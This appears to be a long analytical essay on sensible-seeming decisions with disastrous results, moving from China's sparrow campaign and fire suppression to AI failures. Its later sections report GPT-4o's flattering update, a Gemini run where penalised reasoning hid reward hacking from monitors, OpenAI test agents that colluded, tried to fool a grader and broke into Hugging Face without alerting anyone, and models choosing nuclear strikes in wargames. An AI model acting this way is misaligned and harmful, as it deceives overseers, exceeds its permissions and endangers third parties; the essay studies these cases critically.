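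*Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how China's 1958 campaign to kill sparrows affected harvests and the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. Nobody had counted the sparrows before the campaign, so the paper uses climate, soil and modern bird sightings to score how well each county suited them. It then compares harvests in high-scoring and low-scoring counties before and after 1958, using records that local historians compiled decades later, when there was no longer pressure to exaggerate. Harvests in the two groups followed similar trends before the campaign. Afterwards, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an additional 5.3 percent of average rice output and 8.7 percent of average wheat output. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did better in the counties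 more suitable for sparrows, as one would expect if insects were to blame.

A standard model of predators and prey shows how killing birds can do so much damage. Pests multiply at a rate r, and predators remove them at a rate proportional to the number of predators. When the two rates are equal, the pest population holds steady. If people then kill a fifth of the predators, the pests begin to grow at a fifth of r, and this growth compounds. In simulations by Frank and colleagues, losing 1 to 20 percent of the predators raised crop damage by up to 40 percent. They offer the simulation only as an illustration, since nobody measured pest numbers in China at the time.

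Nationwide, the study attributes 19.6 percent of the crops lost during the famine to the killing of sparrows, along with 1.95 million deaths, or about 6.5 percent of all deaths in those years. The crop estimate is fairly robust, and the most cautious version still gives 12.7 percent. The death estimate is less certain. The lowest versions give 1.8 to 2 percent of the same total, or a little under 600,000 people. The effect on deaths is clear in 1960, the worst year, but it can't be distinguished from zero when averaged over 1958 to 1961 using the exact suitability score.

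The loss of the sparrows alone probably would not have killed so many people. The government took a share of each county's grain, and it set its demands on the mistaken assumption that killing sparrows would raise harvests. It therefore demanded more from counties that had eliminated their sparrows, even though harvests there were falling. In 1960 a vice premier was still praising the campaign for raising yields, and the government did not correct its demands until 1961.

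VoxDev, summarising the study, calls the campaign's logic "not irrational on its face" and blames a failure to anticipate second-order effects, although Zhu Xi had warned of them. The problem was that nobody could stop the campaign on the strength of his warning. Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list in March 1960, after insects had spread and scientists had objected again. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union. Rice and wheat harvests in the affected counties had recovered by about 1965.

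### Putting out every fire

In 1935 the US Forest Service adopted a rule that crews should control every fire by ten o'clock the morning after someone reported it. The rule was understandable, because a small fire is cheap to put out, nobody can be sure it will stay small, and an official who lets it burn will get the blame if it reaches a town.

Suppressing wildfires has two side effects. First, vegetation that would have burned in a mild fire stays in the forest and feeds a later one. Foresters have known about this since at least the early 1970s. The second effect is immediate. Crews can put out mild fires but not the most intense ones, so the fires that remain are mostly severe. According to an article by the ecologist Mark Kreider in The Invading Sea, about 2 percent of American wildfires escape suppression, and they account for about 98 percent of the area burned in a typical year.

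*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) measured this second effect by simulating millions of fires, running each one several times under identical weather and changing only the firefighting. When crews fought every fire as hard as they could, the share of a fire's area that burned severely more than doubled compared with no firefighting. On average, this raised severity by the same amount as 102 years of drying from climate change. The largest 1 percent of fires accounted for 91 percent of the burned area, compared with 4 percent when nobody fought them. As the climate dried, the burned area doubled every 14 years, instead of every 39 years without firefighting.

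These figures are easy to misread because suppression still reduced the total area burned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region has 90 mild fires of 100 hectares each, which burn 10 percent of their area severely, and 10 extreme fires of 1,000 hectares each, which burn 60 percent of theirs severely. Then 6,900 of 19,000 hectares burn severely, or 36 percent. If crews put out all the mild fires, the severe share rises to 60 percent, but the severely burned area falls to 6,000 hectares. If the vegetation saved by suppression then makes the extreme fires 15 percent larger, the severely burned area returns to 6,900 hectares, and any further growth pushes it above the original level.

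Kreider and colleagues left this build-up out of their comparison of firefighting policies, so they may have underestimated the harm. They also assumed even, unbroken fuel on a uniform slope and a climate scenario with very high emissions. Another simulation study, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, found that strong, active firefighting in Mediterranean landscapes could cut the burned area by up to about 89 percent, and that large fires then made up a smaller share of it. The results differ at least partly because Kreider and colleagues assumed that crews could do almost nothing against the most intense fires. Of the three policies, fire suppression is the least clearly a disaster. It has saved many homes, and whether it does more good than harm in the long run depends on how fast fuel builds up and how often extreme weather comes.

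Fire suppression is also hard to give up. Because crews put out the mild fires, most people encounter only the severe ones, which makes them less willing to let any fire burn. Kreider and colleagues recommend letting mild fires spread where that is safe and fighting intense ones harder. In their simulations, this reduced the share of burning that was severe by about 17 percent compared with no firefighting. But letting fires spread may be too dangerous near houses, and it becomes harder as the climate dries.

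### Scott's four conditions

Scott thought the worst state-led disasters combined four things. Officials simplified nature and society so that they could count and manage them. Planners had sweeping confidence in scientific design, which Scott called *high modernism*. An authoritarian state was willing to force the design on people. Society was too weak to resist, often after a war, a revolution or a depression.

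All four conditions were present in China in 1958. American fire policy also involved plenty of simplification and confidence, but it arose in a democracy, and most citizens wanted it. So a policy can go wrong without the last two conditions, though their absence may help explain why the American policy did much less damage and why scientists could argue against it in public for decades.

An AI system used across a society could easily meet the condition of simplification, because it acts on what its designers record and score. It could handle far more detail than a Prussian timber table, perhaps tracking every tree. But that would help only if its objective, which is also a proxy, gave weight to what the villagers and the soil needed. Some practical knowledge is also never written down, so the system couldn't learn it from records.

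The people who use an AI system are as likely to be overconfident as the system itself. China's rice and wheat output had doubled between 1950 and 1957, which must have made it easier to believe in the next plan. People could come to trust an AI with a long record of good results in the same way, even in situations unlike any it had handled before.

Coercive power is the condition that AI is least likely to meet on its own. Farmers can ignore a chatbot's bad advice unless a ministry uses the same system to set their grain quotas. Automation could also make coercion easier by reducing the need for people to cooperate. The campaign against sparrows needed millions of people to bang pots, and they could have slowed it by staying at home.

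A society could also lose the ability to resist even if no one represses it. If every bank and hospital relies on the same system, a person it treats badly has nowhere else to go. The society also loses the variety of local arrangements that Ostrom valued.

### What Scott's critics say

Scott's main lesson is that planners ignore the practical knowledge of people on the spot. The sparrow campaign doesn't fit this very well, because local farmers had complained about the birds and trained scientists had defended them. *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), an essay on the book, reads Scott as objecting to authoritarian power rather than science, which fits better. On that reading, what mattered in 1958 was Mao's power to overrule everyone, whatever kind of knowledge they had.

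The economist Brad DeLong thinks the book confirms Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises's arguments against central planning, though Scott tried hard to distance himself from them. If the fault lies with the state, leaving decisions to markets should help. But Preserved Stories' *The link between James C. Scott's Seeing Like a State (1998)* reports that Scott thought free-market systems could bring the four conditions together just as well as socialist ones. Private companies build most AI systems, so the relevance of Scott's argument to AI depends largely on this claim.

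The same article describes a criticism by the anthropologist James Ferguson, who argued in 2005 that modern investment often goes to scattered profitable places and skips those in between, rather than imposing a uniform order on a whole country. AI companies might similarly serve paying customers and neglect everyone else, which would be harmful, but in a different way from what Scott describes.

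Historians have also corrected parts of the forestry story. Scott describes how German methods spread to Southeast Asia, where they did further ecological damage. Vandergeest and Peluso found that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization did more than colonial networks to spread professional forestry there, although many colonial foresters went to work for the organization.

### Smallpox and the selection problem

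Central plans have also had great successes. In 1967, when smallpox still infected more than ten million people a year, the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Veterinarians had eradicated rinderpest, a cattle plague, by 2011. Governments banned leaded petrol for cars country by country, and the last country still selling it stopped in 2021.

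The smallpox campaign had much in common with the war on sparrows. A central body set out to wipe out an enemy everywhere, using a vast number of local workers and, in parts of South Asia, some forced vaccination. But the smallpox virus did nothing useful, and it had no animal host in which to survive. The number of cases also closely matched what people cared about. Because the disease was easy to recognise, staff learned within weeks whether their methods were working. They found that they could often stop an outbreak by vaccinating only the people around each case, and the campaign changed its methods accordingly.

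Nobody knows how many large programmes turned out like smallpox eradication and how many like the sparrow campaign. People write books about disasters because disasters seem to teach something, while programmes that work become part of ordinary life. Suppose that governments have run 1,000 large programmes and 20 ended in disaster. If historians write about half of the disasters and 10 of the other 980 programmes, a reader will find ten disasters and ten successes, and may conclude that such programmes fail half the time, when the true rate is 2 percent. The reader could equally have found the same twenty histories if half of all programmes had ended in disaster.

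Scott's four conditions have this weakness too, because he arrived at them largely by looking at what failures had in common. Testing them would require a list of programmes that met all four, chosen regardless of how they ended. Some of these programmes went well, at least for a time. China's death rate fell steadily from 1954 to 1957 under the government that soon afterwards launched a campaign to kill sparrows, though some of that fall was probably recovery from years of war.

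Comparing places within a single case avoids part of the problem. Frank and colleagues compared counties under the same government and campaign that differed in how well they suited sparrows. Their finding that killing sparrows reduced harvests therefore doesn't depend on how anyone chose the case, but we can't learn from it how often such campaigns go wrong.

The historical record may also leave out failures. Some take so long to appear that nobody connects them with their cause, and governments have reasons to hide others. The Chinese government officially called the famine the "Three Years of Natural Disasters", although later research found no sudden or abnormal change in the weather. Historians had long suspected that killing the sparrows made the famine worse, but Frank and colleagues' estimate came 67 years after the campaign began.

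## Where have real AI systems failed in this way?

AI companies can often find their mistakes within days or weeks instead of decades, because software keeps detailed records. OpenAI and Google have published accounts of three failures from 2025 and 2026. None came close to a catastrophe, but we can use them to check how far the pattern of sensible decisions with bad results fits real AI systems.

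### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

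OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model's answers are scored using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

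To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal takes 3 points off an answer for flattery, and each of three changes adds 1.2 points for it. Flattery still lowers the score by 1.8 points with one change and by 0.6 with two. With all three, it raises the score by 0.6, so training pushes the model towards flattery, even though a team that tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong.

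But OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it, so the interaction between the changes can't be the whole explanation. The automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

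The trial results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings it had just used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in such a trial because it flattered users. Waiting would also have done little harm, since the old version worked and OpenAI went back to it within days. The release made sense locally only to someone who accepted the test results without question.

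The users' own choices fit the pattern better. A user can reasonably give a thumbs-up to a pleasing answer, but the rating also helps shape the answers that millions of other people get, and the user has no reason to think about those people. This effect on others is an externality, though the effect of each click is tiny.

OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, and by Sunday early use and feedback had shown that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could affect people's mental health or make them rely too much on the chatbot, but it didn't estimate how many people the update had harmed. It has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good.

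### Google's misapplied penalty

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how a model reached its result. They look for problems such as *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut its designers didn't intend, such as writing a program that passes the tests without doing the job. Penalising such shortcuts makes sense, but *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

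Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent during the run, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who watched only the hacking-related terms would have concluded that the penalty was working. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

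If the 26 percent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number of shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most of the drop in hacking terms would then have come from a change in how the model wrote about its shortcuts, and very little from a change in what it did.

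Suppose a passing solution earns 1 point, honest work passes 40 percent of the time, and a shortcut always passes. If a model loses 0.5 points for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning, it earns 0.5 by taking the shortcut openly, 0.4 on average by working honestly, and 1 by taking the shortcut silently. Raising the penalty to 0.7 makes the open shortcut worse than honest work, but the silent shortcut still earns 1. In this example, no penalty on the reasoning alone can make honest work the best choice.

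After Google hid the model's reasoning in a comparable run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, since shortcuts might have become more common anyway as training went on.

The run is a clear case of a proxy objective failing, because the penalty fell on talk about shortcuts, which the model could reduce while still taking them. It is a weaker example of a sensible decision with a bad result, since the penalty reached the reasoning by mistake. But another developer could easily do the same thing on purpose, because someone who reads a model's plan to cheat will naturally want to punish the plan. Dragan and Popa give this run as an example of why Google's policy is not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

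Google found the effect when it re-examined an existing run to estimate what such training does. The run was small and didn't contribute to any model Google released, so there is no sign that it harmed anyone.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account in August. On the same day, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research published an independent one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and what they wrote in their reasoning.

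The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. In each task, an agent had to use one specified weakness to obtain a hidden piece of text, called a flag. According to the instructions, any other approach would fail. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how dangerous its models could be and what safeguards they need. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards because they would have hidden the models' full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access.

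Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

On 8 July, one agent concluded after hours of work that its task had no solution. It had noticed that other agents were using the same internal software store, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

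Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a grader would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. Hundreds of them tried to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it. Some thought that data on Hugging Face might contain clues. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials exposed online, and the next day the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

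After one agent showed that a break-in was possible, the share of active agents taking part rose within hours from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. In all, about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so these 700 were at most a few percent of the total. Most agents never found the board, so the participation rates apply only to those that did.

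### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
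| To carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To get the program in their task reset | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was not part of the task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

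A few agents behaved better. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and OpenAI found others that called the activity unethical and declined to take part. The group also dropped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, after one agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access. The agents still had some ethical limits, but these were badly out of proportion, since the agents were already breaking into a company's servers when they rejected the email.

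Agents were even less likely to warn a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans, and none did so. Some agents wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, but they did not look for a way. Others posted their concerns on the message board, as if it were a proper authority.

This evidence has serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and thought it might describe the agents too charitably. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was a small test. A model's written reasoning can also omit what it is doing, as happened in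 Google's run. The counts of who took part are probably more reliable than the classification of their motives.

### Were the agents' choices sensible?

An agent stuck on an impossible task may reasonably ask for help, and OpenAI trains its models to work together on some tasks. So posting the first message on the board was close to a locally sensible decision, even though OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. But joining the attack was wrong from the start by any ordinary standard. The agents had permission to attack one program in a test, and many of them recognised that this permission did not cover Hugging Face.

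The choice looks sensible only if the agent's score is all that counts. Suppose an agent with an impossible task sees a 1 percent chance that the break-in will help it pass. If it stops honestly, it scores nothing, while joining is worth 0.01 of a pass on average, so it joins. If it counted the harm to Hugging Face as a loss of 0.02 of a pass, it would stop. The agents could evidently describe the harm, but they gave it too little weight when they acted.

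OpenAI found that the attack did not even improve the agents' scores. Its version of the grader checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had already calculated. Instead, they spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist.

The agents also made sacrifices for the group, which selfish players in a social dilemma do not do. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help others. One that still had a very large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues found little sign of agents living off the work of others. The failure was therefore closer to what Hammond and colleagues call collusion than to a lack of cooperation, and much of the harm fell on Hugging Face.

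Activity on the board escalated from asking for help, to sharing answers, to studying the grader, to breaking into a company, but most of the attackers did not go through all those steps. Many came across the board when the attack was under way and joined quickly. The attack seems to have looked normal to them, or even authorised, because hundreds of others were already taking part.

Removing any one agent would probably have changed little, which fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of a structural risk. Agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board when it rebuilt the software store in early July, and agents separately created two new ones within hours on 8 July. But we can't tell from this how much of the behaviour came from the group and how much from the models' training, since most of the agents were copies of the same model. Laboratory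 studies can separate the two better because they can change one agent or rule at a time.

Unlike a herdsman in Hardin's commons, who barely helps the pasture by keeping one animal off it, a single agent in this case might have stopped the whole attack by getting a warning to someone at OpenAI.

### What OpenAI's staff decided

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's technical report describes it as trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. These traits are useful because a persistent model finishes hard jobs and collaborating agents can divide up large ones. But OpenAI gave this model tasks that had no solution and no safe way to give up, along with a shared service through which agents could find one another. One of the training runs that produced the model had rewarded attempts to probe the systems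 around a task, and such attempts had become more common during that run.

OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to agents using the software store as a message board and a way to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' heavy use crashed the store. Staff repaired it, closed the weakness they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders who handled the crash did not understand how important the message board was.

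Some of these decisions were locally sensible. Measuring how dangerous a model is requires testing it without its full safeguards, and restarting the tests was reasonable for people who believed they had fixed the problem. The decision of 27 June is harder to defend, because the responders already knew that agents meant to be isolated were communicating. A test of hacking skill produces a lot of activity that looks suspicious, which may be why they let it continue.

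OpenAI did not run the monitors that read its models' written reasoning on these tests, although it used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight. In a later test, OpenAI found that the standing instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around an ExploitGym task.

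The goal, the interaction between agents and OpenAI's decisions all contributed to the failure. The goal rewarded passing and gave no credit for recognising that a task was impossible. By interacting, many stuck agents became a capable group. But OpenAI's decisions seem the most important, because the company set the goal, provided the shared service and could have stopped the tests. Even if the agents had been just as willing to attack, better monitoring could have caught them before they reached Hugging Face.

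The independent investigation can't settle how much blame the staff deserve. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The warnings in May and June, and the response to them, are known mainly from OpenAI's account.

### How much harm did the attack do?

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public datasets. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not link the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, after a separate alarm about activity on its internal systems, where other agents had gained control of a research cluster.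 OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that Hugging Face had found no sign that anyone had altered its public models, but was still checking whether the attack had affected partners' or customers' data. The consequences for OpenAI included a long investigation, a rebuilt research system and a pause in some of its training. These effects are serious for the companies involved but very far from a catastrophe.

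OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the independent investigators used the same term in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and added that it might be the last one we get. The agents' capabilities support calling the incident a warning shot, but the claim that it might be the last is a guess, and the incident offers little evidence for or against it.

### Did the agents go rogue?

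Many journalists described the agents as having gone "rogue". Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* collects examples, including a report in The Hill that used the word and an Associated Press story that mentioned James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*.

Several experts objected to the headlines. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the system had done what OpenAI asked and had found a way to cheat. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argued that the headlines' wording credits the models with an intent they don't have, which lets OpenAI avoid responsibility for neglecting basic engineering while making its products look extremely powerful. Cybernetic Forests' essay *Models Don't Go Rogue* also rejects the headlines.

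The missing monitors, and the decision to let the tests continue after the alarm in June, support Khlaaf's point about responsibility. But a company can be at fault for failing to contain a system that also behaves badly. Better engineering would probably have prevented the break-in, but hundreds of agents still took part, when given the chance, in something that many of them had described as out of bounds.

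Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but unfair if it meant that a model had developed malicious goals of its own. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, accepted that the models were still trying to maximise their test scores, but found it deeply misleading to conclude that they had not gone rogue. In a classic thought experiment about dangerous AI, the machine also keeps the goal people gave it, so Haggstrom's argument is the stronger one for anyone worried about perverse instantiation.

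The agents only partly kept their original goal, though both sides of this exchange assume they did. Woodward was speaking before OpenAI published its full report. We now know that some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group, though nobody had asked them to, and one wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. These agents had taken on aims from one another, which OpenAI lists among the causes of the incident, but they hadn't become malicious.

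Samuel Hammond, cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, defines "rogue AI" more narrowly, as a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. He describes the Hugging Face agents as merely misbehaving. The investigation mostly supports him. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote about getting past automated security checks that blocked them, but rarely wrote about hiding from people, and then only weakly.

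## What do language models do in simulated nuclear crises?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were helping one another, but rivals can also cause a disaster together, even if each only wants to be safe. Weapons that protect one country usually threaten its neighbour. The neighbour arms in response, and both end up poorer and in more danger. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argued in 1976 that leaders' biases make it worse. As *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises his argument, leaders misread their adversaries' intentions, and hostility often spirals from harmless beginnings.

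Suppose two countries each decide whether to arm. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for the country making the choice.

| The country's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Arm | 8 | 4 |

Both countries most prefer peace without weapons. If a country thinks its rival will arm with probability p, not arming is worth 10(1 − p) on average, and arming is worth 8(1 − p) + 4p. Arming is therefore better whenever p is above one third.

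Suppose each country puts the probability at 20 percent, so both hold back. One of them then builds an air-defence system. The other can't tell whether the system is for protection or for cover during an attack, so it raises its estimate to 40 percent and arms. The first country sees the new weapons and arms too. Both now get 4 instead of 10, and neither would gain by disarming alone. Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, these countries armed only out of fear, so believable reassurance could have stopped the spiral.

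By 2023 the US Defense Department was testing language models for military planning. Several groups of researchers have since put models in charge of simulated rival states to see whether they escalate, meaning they move to more severe actions.

### Eight nations for fourteen days

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first of these experiments. In each simulation, eight copies of one model governed eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. The nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and could send one another messages. The researchers tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. They ran each model ten times from a peaceful start, ten times after an invasion and ten times after a cyberattack.

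Rivera and colleagues measured escalation by scoring each action: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for military posturing, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. The average score was above zero on the first day for every model and starting scenario, but this can happen even when acts of de-escalation outnumber acts of posturing, because one act of posturing cancels two of de-escalation. The average was also higher on the last day than on the first, though most of these increases were too small to be statistically clear. GPT-3.5's score rose the most after a peaceful opening, from about 10 to 26. GPT-4's score more than doubled by the eighth day of the same scenario and then fell most of the way back.

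GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In simulations that began peacefully, nuclear strikes made up only about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions. But the eight nations took hundreds of actions in two weeks, so GPT-3.5 still averaged about one strike per simulation.

The arms build-up was more consistent than the violence. Military capacity grew under every model in every scenario, although the nations could have disarmed and would have gained political stability by doing so. In one simulation, Claude 2 played Purple, a nation described as promoting peace. It wrote that it aimed to de-escalate tensions over a cyberattack, and on the same turn it increased its military capacity. A security dilemma starts this way, although arming carried little penalty in this simulation and some of the other nations did want to expand.

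In some cases the build-up ended in a nuclear strike that a model justified as a way to end the conflict, which strategists call "escalating to de-escalate". GPT-3.5, playing Red, launched a full nuclear attack after Purple acquired nuclear weapons. Its stated reasons were to remove the threat and to establish "Red's dominance in the region", so its reasoning was only partly defensive.

GPT-4-Base explained a full nuclear attack with the words "I just want to have peace in the world." Although this resembles perverse instantiation, it is poor evidence that the model reasoned its way from a worthy goal to nuclear war. GPT-4-Base is a raw text predictor that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or to be safe. Where the researchers had asked for its private reasoning, it also produced "blahblah blahblah blah" and the opening text of *Star Wars*.

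Nuclear strikes made up about 7 percent of GPT-4-Base's actions, while GPT-4, which had received further training, made none in the same scenarios.

### Models and human experts

Human players might escalate too, so the models' choices need to be compared with what people do in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave 107 national security experts, divided into 21 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-guided weapon. After the weapon misfired and killed Chinese sailors, they planned a response. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same game separately, each simulating a whole team and its discussion.

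GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. The models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first move, but there was no clear pattern in the second. GPT-3.5 was generally more violent than GPT-4, for example in firing at Chinese vessels and letting the weapon fire automatically.

The models were poor at imitating individual people. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the simulated teams did. The players' discussions also contained little real argument, a quality Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". A government that used such a model to predict an adversary's response could get the same answer whether the adversary was cautious or reckless.

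Like the models, the experts were playing a game in which no real lives were at stake. Still, this is the only main experiment that compares models with people, and its results are milder than those of Rivera and colleagues. It offered no nuclear options, so it doesn't show whether people would have used nuclear weapons less often than the models in the other studies.

### Payne's 21 games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what it intended to do and then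 chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had decided.

The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Since one side's gain was the other's loss, two players who both wanted peace couldn't both do well. This is harsher than the security dilemma, in which both countries would be happy to hold back.

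Each model played 14 times in the tournament, counting a game against itself as two. The table shows how often it reached each level. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic ones are aimed at cities and other targets in the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Tactical use or beyond | Strategic threat or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
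| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The tactical use column may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons, because it counts every action from a limited strike upwards, including two that are threats of strategic attack.

GPT-5.2 escalated and won more often when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical level in 17 percent of its games and lost all four games against other models. With one, it reached that level in every game and won six of eight. In a contest over mining rights, it was behind on the final turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a limited strike and won.

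That decision was locally sensible under the rules, because a losing player had nothing to gain from restraint on the last turn. Whoever held more territory on turn 15 took everything, regardless of how many people died. The game then ended, so the other side could not retaliate.

The deadlines may not explain the whole change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the models read that an enemy was about to attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that the nation's survival was at stake and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story.

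The models never used any of the eight conciliatory actions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Their mildest action was returning their forces to their original positions, which they did 45 times. Payne found the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". It is less puzzling given that conceding tended to lose territory, some of the stories included a warning that backing down would invite more challenges, and the scoring did not reward peace for its own sake.

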